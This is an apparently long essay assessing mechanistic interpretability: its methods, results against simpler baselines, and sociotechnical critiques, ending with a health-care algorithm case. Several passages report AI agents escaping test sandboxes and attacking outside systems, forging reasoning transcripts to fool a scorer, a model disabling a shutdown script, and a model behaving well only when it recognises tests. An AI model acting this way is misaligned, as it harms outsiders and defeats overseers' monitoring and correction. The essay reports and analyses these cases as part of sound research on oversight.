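# Sociotechnical critiques of mechanistic interpretability: whom the research serves and whom it leaves out

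## What are mechanistic interpretability and the sociotechnical objections to it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that cause it. Its researchers work at universities, at non-profit institutes and at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A neural network's behaviour needs explaining because nobody writes its rules by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

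Some scholars criticise mechanistic interpretability from a sociotechnical view of AI, which considers a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces the term "sociotechnical" to the 1950s, when researchers examined the social upheaval that followed the mechanisation of coal mining. Today's critics hold, roughly, that much of what goes wrong with AI starts outside the model, and that a research programme devoted to the model's insides has drawbacks.

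### One sentence inside a small model

A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". It computes this using roughly 124 million weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The numbers it computes afresh for each text are called activations. At every token, GPT-2 small keeps a running list of 768 activations, which researchers call the residual stream, and each of its twelve layers reads the list and adds to it. The list at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial values, before any layer has processed them, and everything the layers so far have added. This lets researchers remove or replace one contribution and see what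 changes.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this to work out how the model gets to "Mary". They focused on GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. For each head, they ran the sentence with that head's activations replaced by those it produces on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how far the model's preference for Mary over John fell. Working backwards from the output, they found a short procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and others use that signal to turn attention away from John. The last heads, which the team called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

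A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and this one has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tested it by knocking out heads, replacing their activations with averages that erase the particular names but preserve the grammar. The circuit did well on several such tests but failed the hardest. The team was surprised to find that backup heads began doing the name movers' job when the name movers were knocked out, and that a few heads consistently pushed towards the wrong answer. The team also left the MLP blocks, which make up the other half of each layer, largely unexplained, although the model cannot do the task when all of them except the first are removed. The work covered only one sentence pattern, in a model that was already small by the standards of 2022.

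Engineers design a model's heads, but the information passing through the model seldom comes in such convenient units, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name. They commonly assume that each feature is a direction φ in the space of activations, so that h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each α is the strength of its feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. To find the directions, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild h from a long list of features, with a training penalty that discourages it from using more than a few at once.

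The Mary and John sentence shows both the attraction of such features and the trouble with them. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 variants of the sentence and decomposed its activations into 24,576 features. Wang and colleagues had found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead required the model to produce the right name, which it did in 79.7% of cases. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which John gave somebody "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 sentences with other objects. One feature fired strongly on the failures and hardly at all elsewhere, and a language model had labelled it "cryptographic keys". A reader could easily conclude that the model mistakes house keys for encryption keys and loses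 track of Mary.

Removing the feature's contribution did not fix the failures. When the 45 sentences were run again, the model got two right instead of three. When the study was repeated with five random seeds, the feature ranked first in only one run. A reader who saw only the label and the correlation would have believed an explanation that the experiment did not support.

Researchers also use probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given property from a model's activations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained one on the 768 raw numbers to predict whether GPT-2 small would fail. It scored 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and served as a baseline, a simpler method against which to compare a new one. A classifier using the hundred best features scored 0.927, so the more elaborate method gave readable names but no extra accuracy. Steering means changing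 a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, for instance by adding a multiple of φ to h. Barez and colleagues mention a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests, but they caution that being able to steer along one direction does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

People disagree about which of these activities count as mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network. This includes the Mary and John circuit, because substitutions and knockouts test for causes, but not a probe alone. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals, including probes. The narrow cultural sense covers any research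 a particular community produces, regardless of method. The broad cultural sense covers all AI interpretability research, especially on language models.

The cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" reflect where the term came from. From about 2016, researchers in natural language processing were studying how neural networks handle grammar and meaning, using probes, attention maps and analyses of single neurons. They founded a popular workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference in their discipline had a track for such work. The term came from outside that field. Chris Olah coined it and first used it publicly in a series of posts about image models that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output and were then losing credibility.

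This work was new in computer vision. In 2021 it moved to language models, where it continued what an older research community had been doing for years, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in that community. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research or outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk which deeper understanding might reduce. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some even opposed formal publication for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. When they began to publish at academic conferences, the older community complained of reinvented tools and missing citations. It then largely adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" itself, since the newcomers had the energy and much of the money.

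The two groups have since drawn closer. Saphra co-wrote a survey with Barez and colleagues that describes scattered communities converging under the term "mechanistic interpretability". By the survey's criteria, mechanistic work should engage with a model's internals and make causal claims, which is close to the narrow technical sense of the term.

This ambiguity affects whom a criticism applies to. An objection to what circuits and features can explain concerns methods, so it applies to a university linguist who uses them as much as to an Anthropic employee. An objection to the field's funders or its ties with companies concerns a community, and may not apply to the linguist at all, even if she runs similar experiments.

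### The critics and their claims

Most of the sociotechnical criticism comes from two overlapping fields. One is FAccT, the research community named after the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which studies how AI systems treat people and who is accountable for the results. The other is science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make science and technology and whom the results empower. An STS scholar reading the Mary and John paper might ask who paid for it, why this task seemed worth a team's time, and who can use the answer.

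Their objections tend to arrive in a bundle. They are easier to assess as four separate claims.

1. The research omits social causes. A harm can begin in the data, in an institution's choice of what to predict, or in what an office does with the output. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, gives the premise of this tradition: model behaviour "cannot be understood apart from the institutional settings" in which organisations deploy it. Suppose that GPT-2 small did worse on names that were rare in its training text. A circuit might show where the computation goes astray. The reason for the rarity would lie in who writes on the web and whose writing the developers collected.

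2. The research omits affected people, meaning those who bear the effects of an AI system whether or not they use it. They have little say in which behaviours researchers explain, or in what would count as a satisfactory explanation. This is a claim about agendas, and anyone can check it against what the papers study and whom their authors consulted.

3. The research narrows what safety means. It encourages people to picture safety as a property of a model, something engineers can inspect and repair, and to lose sight of questions such as who controls the system and who profits from it. A critic who wants to establish this has to show an effect on how people think or how governments act, which is harder than showing that a topic is missing from the literature.

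4. The research serves frontier labs. It supplies them with techniques, with trained staff and with a reputation for responsibility. This could hold even if every published circuit were correct.

Evidence for one claim barely supports the others. For example, a team could consult tenants about a model that screens rental applications and still overlook the housing policy behind its scores, and a company could profit from a method that also catches a real danger.

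The obvious reply to the first two claims is that no field studies everything. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. They never promised a social explanation. This reply seems right, and it makes omission alone a fairly weak objection. The objection is stronger when critics add that the omission misleads people, or that work on model internals draws money and attention away from other remedies. Some technical researchers grant that this could happen. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), an otherwise mathematical paper, lists misplaced confidence in safety tools, wider disparities in resources, and distraction from social and governance measures as possible harms of its own approach.

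### Which research the critics have in view

Only some of the texts that make up the sociotechnical case name mechanistic interpretability. Others are about explainable AI in general, a label for any method of giving reasons for a model's output, or about AI safety in general. A claim that is well supported for one of these subjects may need further argument before it applies to another.

The critical texts that name mechanistic interpretability come mostly from people who work in the field or are sympathetic to it. Saphra and Wiegreffe criticise its vocabulary and its insularity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call for scrutiny of its concepts and ethics, and propose philosophers as permanent partners. Sharkey and colleagues devote the last part of their review to problems they call "socio-technical", including how to turn technical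 progress into tools for policy. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume a mechanistic understanding of a model will make it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". These critics raise serious problems, but they want the field to do its work better or explain itself more carefully, and do not argue that it is studying the wrong thing.

That stronger claim appears in the literature on explainable AI. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that some outputs need an explanation in terms of social structure. They count mechanistic interpretability as one of several model-centred approaches, so their argument extends easily to work on circuits and features. Critiques of saliency maps apply less directly, because Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish the field from work on saliency maps, and the faults of those maps may not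 apply to causal experiments.

The texts on AI safety are even further from mechanistic interpretability. Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, object that talk of safety treats the harms people suffer in dealing with humanlike AI as malfunctions or user errors. They prefer to speak of accountability, a relation in which one party must answer to another who can judge it and impose consequences. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, a FAccT paper that draws on STS, call safety a "decoy" that diverts critics from the industry's growing power. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. But safety research includes much besides interpretability, such as testing models from the outside and training them to refuse harmful requests,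 so a count across the whole field cannot show how interpretability compares with the rest.

Much of the FAccT and STS case against mechanistic interpretability thus extends arguments that scholars first made about explainable AI or AI safety. The extension may well be sound, but critics still have to justify it claim by claim. Vertesi and colleagues, for example, did not write about sparse autoencoders, so a critic who quotes them on that subject has to show that their argument applies. Stephen Casper, who belongs to neither community, made the sharpest direct charge of safety washing, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety mainly to improve a company's image. He is a safety researcher and one of Sharkey's co-authors on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

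## What do safety researchers hope to gain from studying a model's internals, and what have they gained?

Casper's charge of safety washing is much weaker if the research makes AI safer. Safety researchers have a fairly clear argument for why it should. It is harder to establish whether it has done so yet, and the answer depends on the method and the task.

### The argument for looking inside

Most of the argument concerns hidden misalignment, meaning aims or reasoning that a model acts on but does not reveal in its outputs. Before releasing a model, developers test it in invented situations. They learn something definite if it misbehaves, but less if it behaves well, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Suppose a model recognises a share d of its tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves at a rate m when it takes the situation for real.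 The measured rate of misbehaviour is then (1 − d) × m, which falls to zero as d approaches 1, whatever m is, and running more tests of the same kind does not change this.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared judging a model by its behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answers may tell you something, but nobody would rely on them. He wanted a "brain scan" for models that would have a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that let users get round safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. Amodei said he would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million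 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

Developers can also study a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the working that many current models write out before they answer. A person or a second model can do the reading. This takes little effort and is often informative, but it only covers the reasoning that a model puts into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of Anthropic's aims dated December 3, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only a model's text will miss more of its reasoning.

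Investigators also need to know why a model acted as it did. An agent that deletes a company's files may have misread an instruction, or it may have understood that it was breaking a rule. These cases need different remedies, even though the damage is the same. Lindsey writes that such inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Anthropic's current aims follow from these needs and are more modest than Amodei's scan. Its interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of a model's mechanisms. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not verbalise and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

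### The break-ins of 2026

In 2025 Amodei conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in truly real-world conditions. Some people found the theoretical arguments for expecting such behaviour compelling and others found them laughable, and he could sympathise with both. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

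Anthropic was also involved. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all four cases, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do.

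These events made part of the concern much less speculative, because models did things to outsiders that their developers neither intended nor noticed in time. The events did not show that the models had secret long-term aims. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two serious faults in the models, neither of which requires a hidden plan: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

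The Hugging Face case comes closer to concealment. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the official reports, describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the message board the agents had used to communicate. The agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete these transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said even its own researchers could no longer access.

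Henry concludes that the people who most needed to see inside the model never did. His complaint is fair, and forged transcripts are a very good reason to want a second source of evidence. But the incident also supports a simpler remedy, which is to monitor chains of thought. OpenAI says the system it now uses for this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Investigators needed something besides text, but whether interpretability could have provided it remains an open question. Henry himself grants that the tools for interpreting this kind of episode are still at an early stage.

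### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Much of the field's effort in 2024 went into sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that matters outside interpretability research. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means deciding from a user's prompt whether the user is asking for help with something harmful.

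The researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests in disguise, for instance wrapped in a role-play. Others were harmless but looked alarming, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with disguises that had not appeared in training. This test matters more because attackers keep inventing new disguises. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do better on it. If a few features captured harmful intent itself, a classifier built on them should not depend on quirks of the training data.

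They found the reverse. A plain linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, scored 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single feature could not fit the training data. One that used about twenty features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost some information. A probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 points lower on unfamiliar prompts.

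The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, and notes that doing so probably helped the probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) similarly found no consistent gain over simple baselines, which could also uncover flaws in a dataset.

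The winning probe also reads activations, so this result does not show that looking inside models has failed. Smith and colleagues thought that developers could already use such probes for cheap monitoring. However, the probe's score counts as a success for mechanistic interpretability only in Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense of the term. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples of it, an advantage that a search for hidden misalignment may lack.

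*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test of steering. It compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests, using 500 concepts. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f), which is low if any one rating is low, so an answer that talks at length about the bridge but ignores the request scores close to zero.

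| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Fine-tuning here means brief extra training on examples. Difference in means, one of the simplest methods that use activations, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as a direction. It beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Steering with an autoencoder feature scored less than a fifth as high as telling the model what to do. The probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept but among the worst at steering,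 so a direction that reveals what a model represents may be of little use for changing what it does.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the autoencoders' result was partly due to poor feature labels, which a language model had written. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by relabelling features, matching them to the topic tags that people put on their Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the relabelled features came close to the LoRA score but still fell short of prompting. So the original figure understated what sparse autoencoders can do. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as controlled damage to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

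AxBench also notes that prompting may be an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow prompts. The benchmark measures control over a cooperative model, and prompting controls such a model better and with fewer resources. But an auditor looking for hidden misalignment cannot assume that the model is cooperating, so instructing it to be honest would not settle the question.

### The turn to "pragmatic interpretability"

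In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of whole networks to solving particular safety problems. It recommends that researchers choose a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem they expect with later ones. They should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and use more elaborate ones only when those fail.

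The team gave blunt reasons. Ambitious work, including its own, had made disappointing progress. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers knock out a component of a network, other components can compensate, as the backup heads did in the Mary and John circuit, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. The team no longer considered GPT-2 small a robustly useful setting for research, because such a small model is too unlike current ones. It still valued sparse autoencoders for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, but recommended building a dataset when researchers have a specific question. The team said the new programme was not really mechanistic interpretability, but something broader.

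One of its examples did not use internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was working through a series of maths problems and had been warned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought and found that what looked like self-preservation was the model trying to follow two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it complied every time.

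Some researchers still favour the older aim of a complete, bottom-up account of neural networks, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between them and the pragmatists. Google DeepMind did not rule out that the older approach would succeed with enough time and investment. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team and a founding figure of the field, sounds less hopeful. In the words of Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Anthropic shifted its priorities in the same direction a year later, though less drastically.

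### What internals have revealed

The best-known success involved a model's ability to recognise tests, which makes behavioural tests unreliable. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

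This is a real gain, because behavioural testing alone had wrongly suggested that the model was safe, and the praise comes from a competitor. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because altering activations can have side effects that resemble misalignment. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't produce the blackmail that the successful one did. The successful direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and required no deep understanding of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

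Studying a model's internals can reveal what its outputs leave out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes the model's activations in plain words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model took some situations for tests, even though its written output never mentioned the possibility.

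Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the new tool outperformed the baselines. Amodei's essay describes an earlier, similar exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with help from interpretability tools. These results are encouraging, but the flaws in the exercises were planted, and the Opus 4.6 audit uncovered a suspicion about tests rather than a harmful aim. None of these cases involved finding a harmful aim that arose by itself and that every other method had missed, which would be much stronger evidence.

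Barez and colleagues have similar doubts about the whole field. They call its link to safer models largely untested, and in November 2026 they wrote that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Those failures are the main reason for studying a model's internals.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

Some safety researchers would cut funding for mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue for this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard large models as complex systems, whose behaviour arises from many weak interactions. In their view, researchers should not expect to explain a model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule.

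Their most interesting argument is that any summary of a model short enough for a person to grasp must leave things out. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, whereas a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. A short summary will tend to leave out the rare cases, where the risks often lie.

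They also point to the field's record. A DeepMind team, for instance, spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task, but the components it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns from more than a decade of work to be "roughly nonexistent", and advise planning on the assumption that the research will fail.

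Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, responds to sceptics of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He lists improvements that interpretability has made possible, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better language model designs, which drew on the discovery of a type of attention head that continues repeated patterns. These examples refute the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful, but they do little to show that it helps with safety, because they are mostly gains in what models can do.

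The compression argument seems right about complete explanations, and it is a serious problem for a scan meant to catch most of what could go wrong. It is much weaker against attempts to answer narrow questions. An auditor doesn't need a short explanation of the whole model to find out whether it takes a situation for a test, and in the Sonnet 4.5 case a very partial understanding was enough. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument therefore counts more against Amodei's aims of 2025 than against Anthropic's aims of late 2026.

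Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they favour representation engineering, a top-down approach that studies and alters patterns across many neurons at once. Hendrycks helped to develop it. It relies on probes and steering, much as the pragmatists do, so the two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. It has also had disappointing results. On AxBench, linear artificial tomography, a technique from the original work on representation engineering, scored 0.127 for steering, slightly below sparse autoencoders, and 0.712 for detection, slightly above them.

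### Failing, and answering the wrong people's questions

Hendrycks and Hiscott say that mechanistic interpretability does not work, while the sociotechnical critics say, among other things, that it addresses the wrong people's questions. Either criticism could be true without the other, though people often conflate them.

Even if the DeepMind probe performed as well on every future prompt as it did in the test, somebody would still have had to decide which prompts count as harmful. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may depend on "the subjective values of the labellers" and of whoever writes the labellers' rules. A score of 0.999 means that the probe agrees with the labels almost perfectly. The sociotechnical objection would still apply, because a nurse whose question about lethal doses is flagged had no say in what counts as harmful.

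Conversely, the research can serve the right person badly. Amodei mentions that the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. An applicant who asks why a bank turned her down is raising the sort of question that sociotechnical critics want researchers to take up. If the bank answered with the label of a sparse autoencoder feature, the label might be as misleading as "cryptographic keys" was for GPT-2 small.

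Different evidence therefore bears on each complaint. Higher scores on AxBench would weaken Hendrycks and Hiscott's case but not the sociotechnical one. Hendrycks and Hiscott propose instead that "we can design safety objectives" and engineer models to comply. That would not satisfy a sociotechnical critic either, and a FAccT scholar would ask who "we" refers to. The two camps do agree that research is a worse use of funds if it fails, whoever it was meant to serve.

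Safety researchers also have a reply to the sociotechnical complaint that does not depend on their results. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but still bore the consequences. When people outside a frontier lab ask why its agents attacked them and whether they will do so again, they have as much interest as the lab in knowing what went on inside the model.

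## Can a model's internals explain harm that comes from the society around it?

When Hugging Face's staff ask why OpenAI's agents attacked them, at least part of the answer lies inside a model. But a patient may ask why a hospital's software passed her over for extra care while healthier people got it. Smart and Kasirzadeh, both then at Google Research, argue that even a perfect account of the software might not answer her question.

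### A class with only one A

Their argument starts from the idea that an explanation answers a why-question, so whether it is adequate depends on the question. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. Before an exam, a teacher decides that a class of fifty will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. She got it because her paper was the best, and being the best mattered because the teacher had fixed the number of As at one. The paper's originality and thoughtfulness don't explain the A on their own, since several classmates may have written papers like that and got Bs.

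But even a teacher who understood every sentence of every paper could not learn from them why the other 49 students missed out on an A. If all fifty had worked twice as hard, 49 would still have missed out.

Smart and Kasirzadeh call an explanation socio-structural if it accounts for a model's output partly by the social structure in which people built and used the model. They take their idea of social structure from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. It covers institutional rules, everyday routines, the distribution of resources, and physical things such as roads and buildings, all of which change slowly and limit people's options. Another philosopher, Sally Haslanger, discusses the example of why women remain economically worse off than men. Some people point to biology, and others to women's choice to put children before careers. Haslanger also considers a structural explanation,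 in which institutions and norms shape that choice. Even if every woman who put children first did choose to, that would not explain why so many more women than men face the choice.

Smart and Kasirzadeh imagine a hiring model that keeps preferring men for senior jobs. A standard explanation method, which splits a score into contributions from each input, accurately shows that one man's ten years of leadership experience added 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years added 0.2 to hers. Auditors then discover that 85% of the executives in the training data were men, and that the model deducts 0.1 for each year of a career gap. Among the candidates, 40% of the women have gaps, averaging two and a half years, compared with 10% of the men. A typical gap therefore lowers a woman's score by 0.25, more than the 0.2 difference due to leadership experience.

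The suggested remedies are modest. The company could cap the credit for unbroken experience, add successful executives with career gaps to the training data, or have a person review candidates whom the model marks down for gaps. None of these remedies provides childcare. A structural explanation need not require a structural remedy, and much of its value here is that engineers can use it to decide what to change.

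### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Their main example comes from *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th percentiles case by case.

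The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. Black patients' blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. The team then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

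The software's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The problem came from its target. Its developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and health systems used that forecast as a measure of need. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

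A better cost forecast would not have helped. Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition adds k dollars to a patient's yearly costs, and that Black patients cost g dollars less than white patients at every level of illness. A white patient with n conditions then costs kn, and a Black patient with m conditions costs km − g. A perfect forecast gives them the same score when kn = km − g, or m = n + g/k. The Black patient must therefore have g/k more conditions to get the same score, and a better forecast can't reduce this difference because it depends only on the actual costs.

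By its own standard the real software was close to fair. Obermeyer and colleagues tested its calibration, which requires that

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

Among patients with the same score R, the average outcome Y should be equal for both groups. The averages were roughly equal when Y was the next year's cost ($5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score), but not when Y was health.

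The team also trained three new predictors that differed only in their target. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The software's maker confirmed the original finding in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the team on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. With the original software, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

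### What a full account of the internals would have added

An accurate trace of every computation in the original software would have made some questions about its treatment of Black patients easy to answer, but most of the important ones would have remained unanswered.

| Question | Would the internals answer it? | What else an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| How did a patient's records produce her score? | Yes | Nothing |
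| Did the software infer race from other inputs? | Partly | Patients' recorded race, for comparison |
| What was the score a forecast of? | Not by themselves | The developers' choice of target |
| Why were Black patients sicker at the same score? | No | Health records and spending data |
| Why did less money go to their care? | No | Evidence on access, trust and discrimination |
| Why did the developers choose cost? | No | The industry's habits and the programme's aims |
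| Why did a patient at the 96th percentile not qualify automatically? | Only her score | The rule that sets the cut-off |

The last question has the same structure as the example of Garfinkel's class. A percentile cut-off admits the top 3% however ill the other 97% are, so a patient's own records cannot fully explain why she missed it. The score also wasn't the final decision for most patients. Doctors could have corrected its bias, but they corrected very little of it. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those ranked as sickest by one of the team's new predictors would have given 26.9%.

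The software had no faulty component to find, because it did what its developers trained it to do. Smart and Kasirzadeh note that explanations centred on the model would probably have highlighted cost as an important input. I think they could have developed this point further, because such an explanation would be incomplete and would also suggest the wrong repair.

 The improved version kept the same inputs, including detailed costs, and changed only the target.

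The same result also counts against the view that only social change can help, because changing the prediction target removed most of the measured gap without any reform of American medicine. However, the 84% refers to illness at a given score, not to the care patients went on to receive. Changing the target also doesn't solve every problem. Kusner and Loftus, who discuss the same software in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), argue that a more accurate model for predicting crime would leave many of the ethical problems of policing in place and could hide them.

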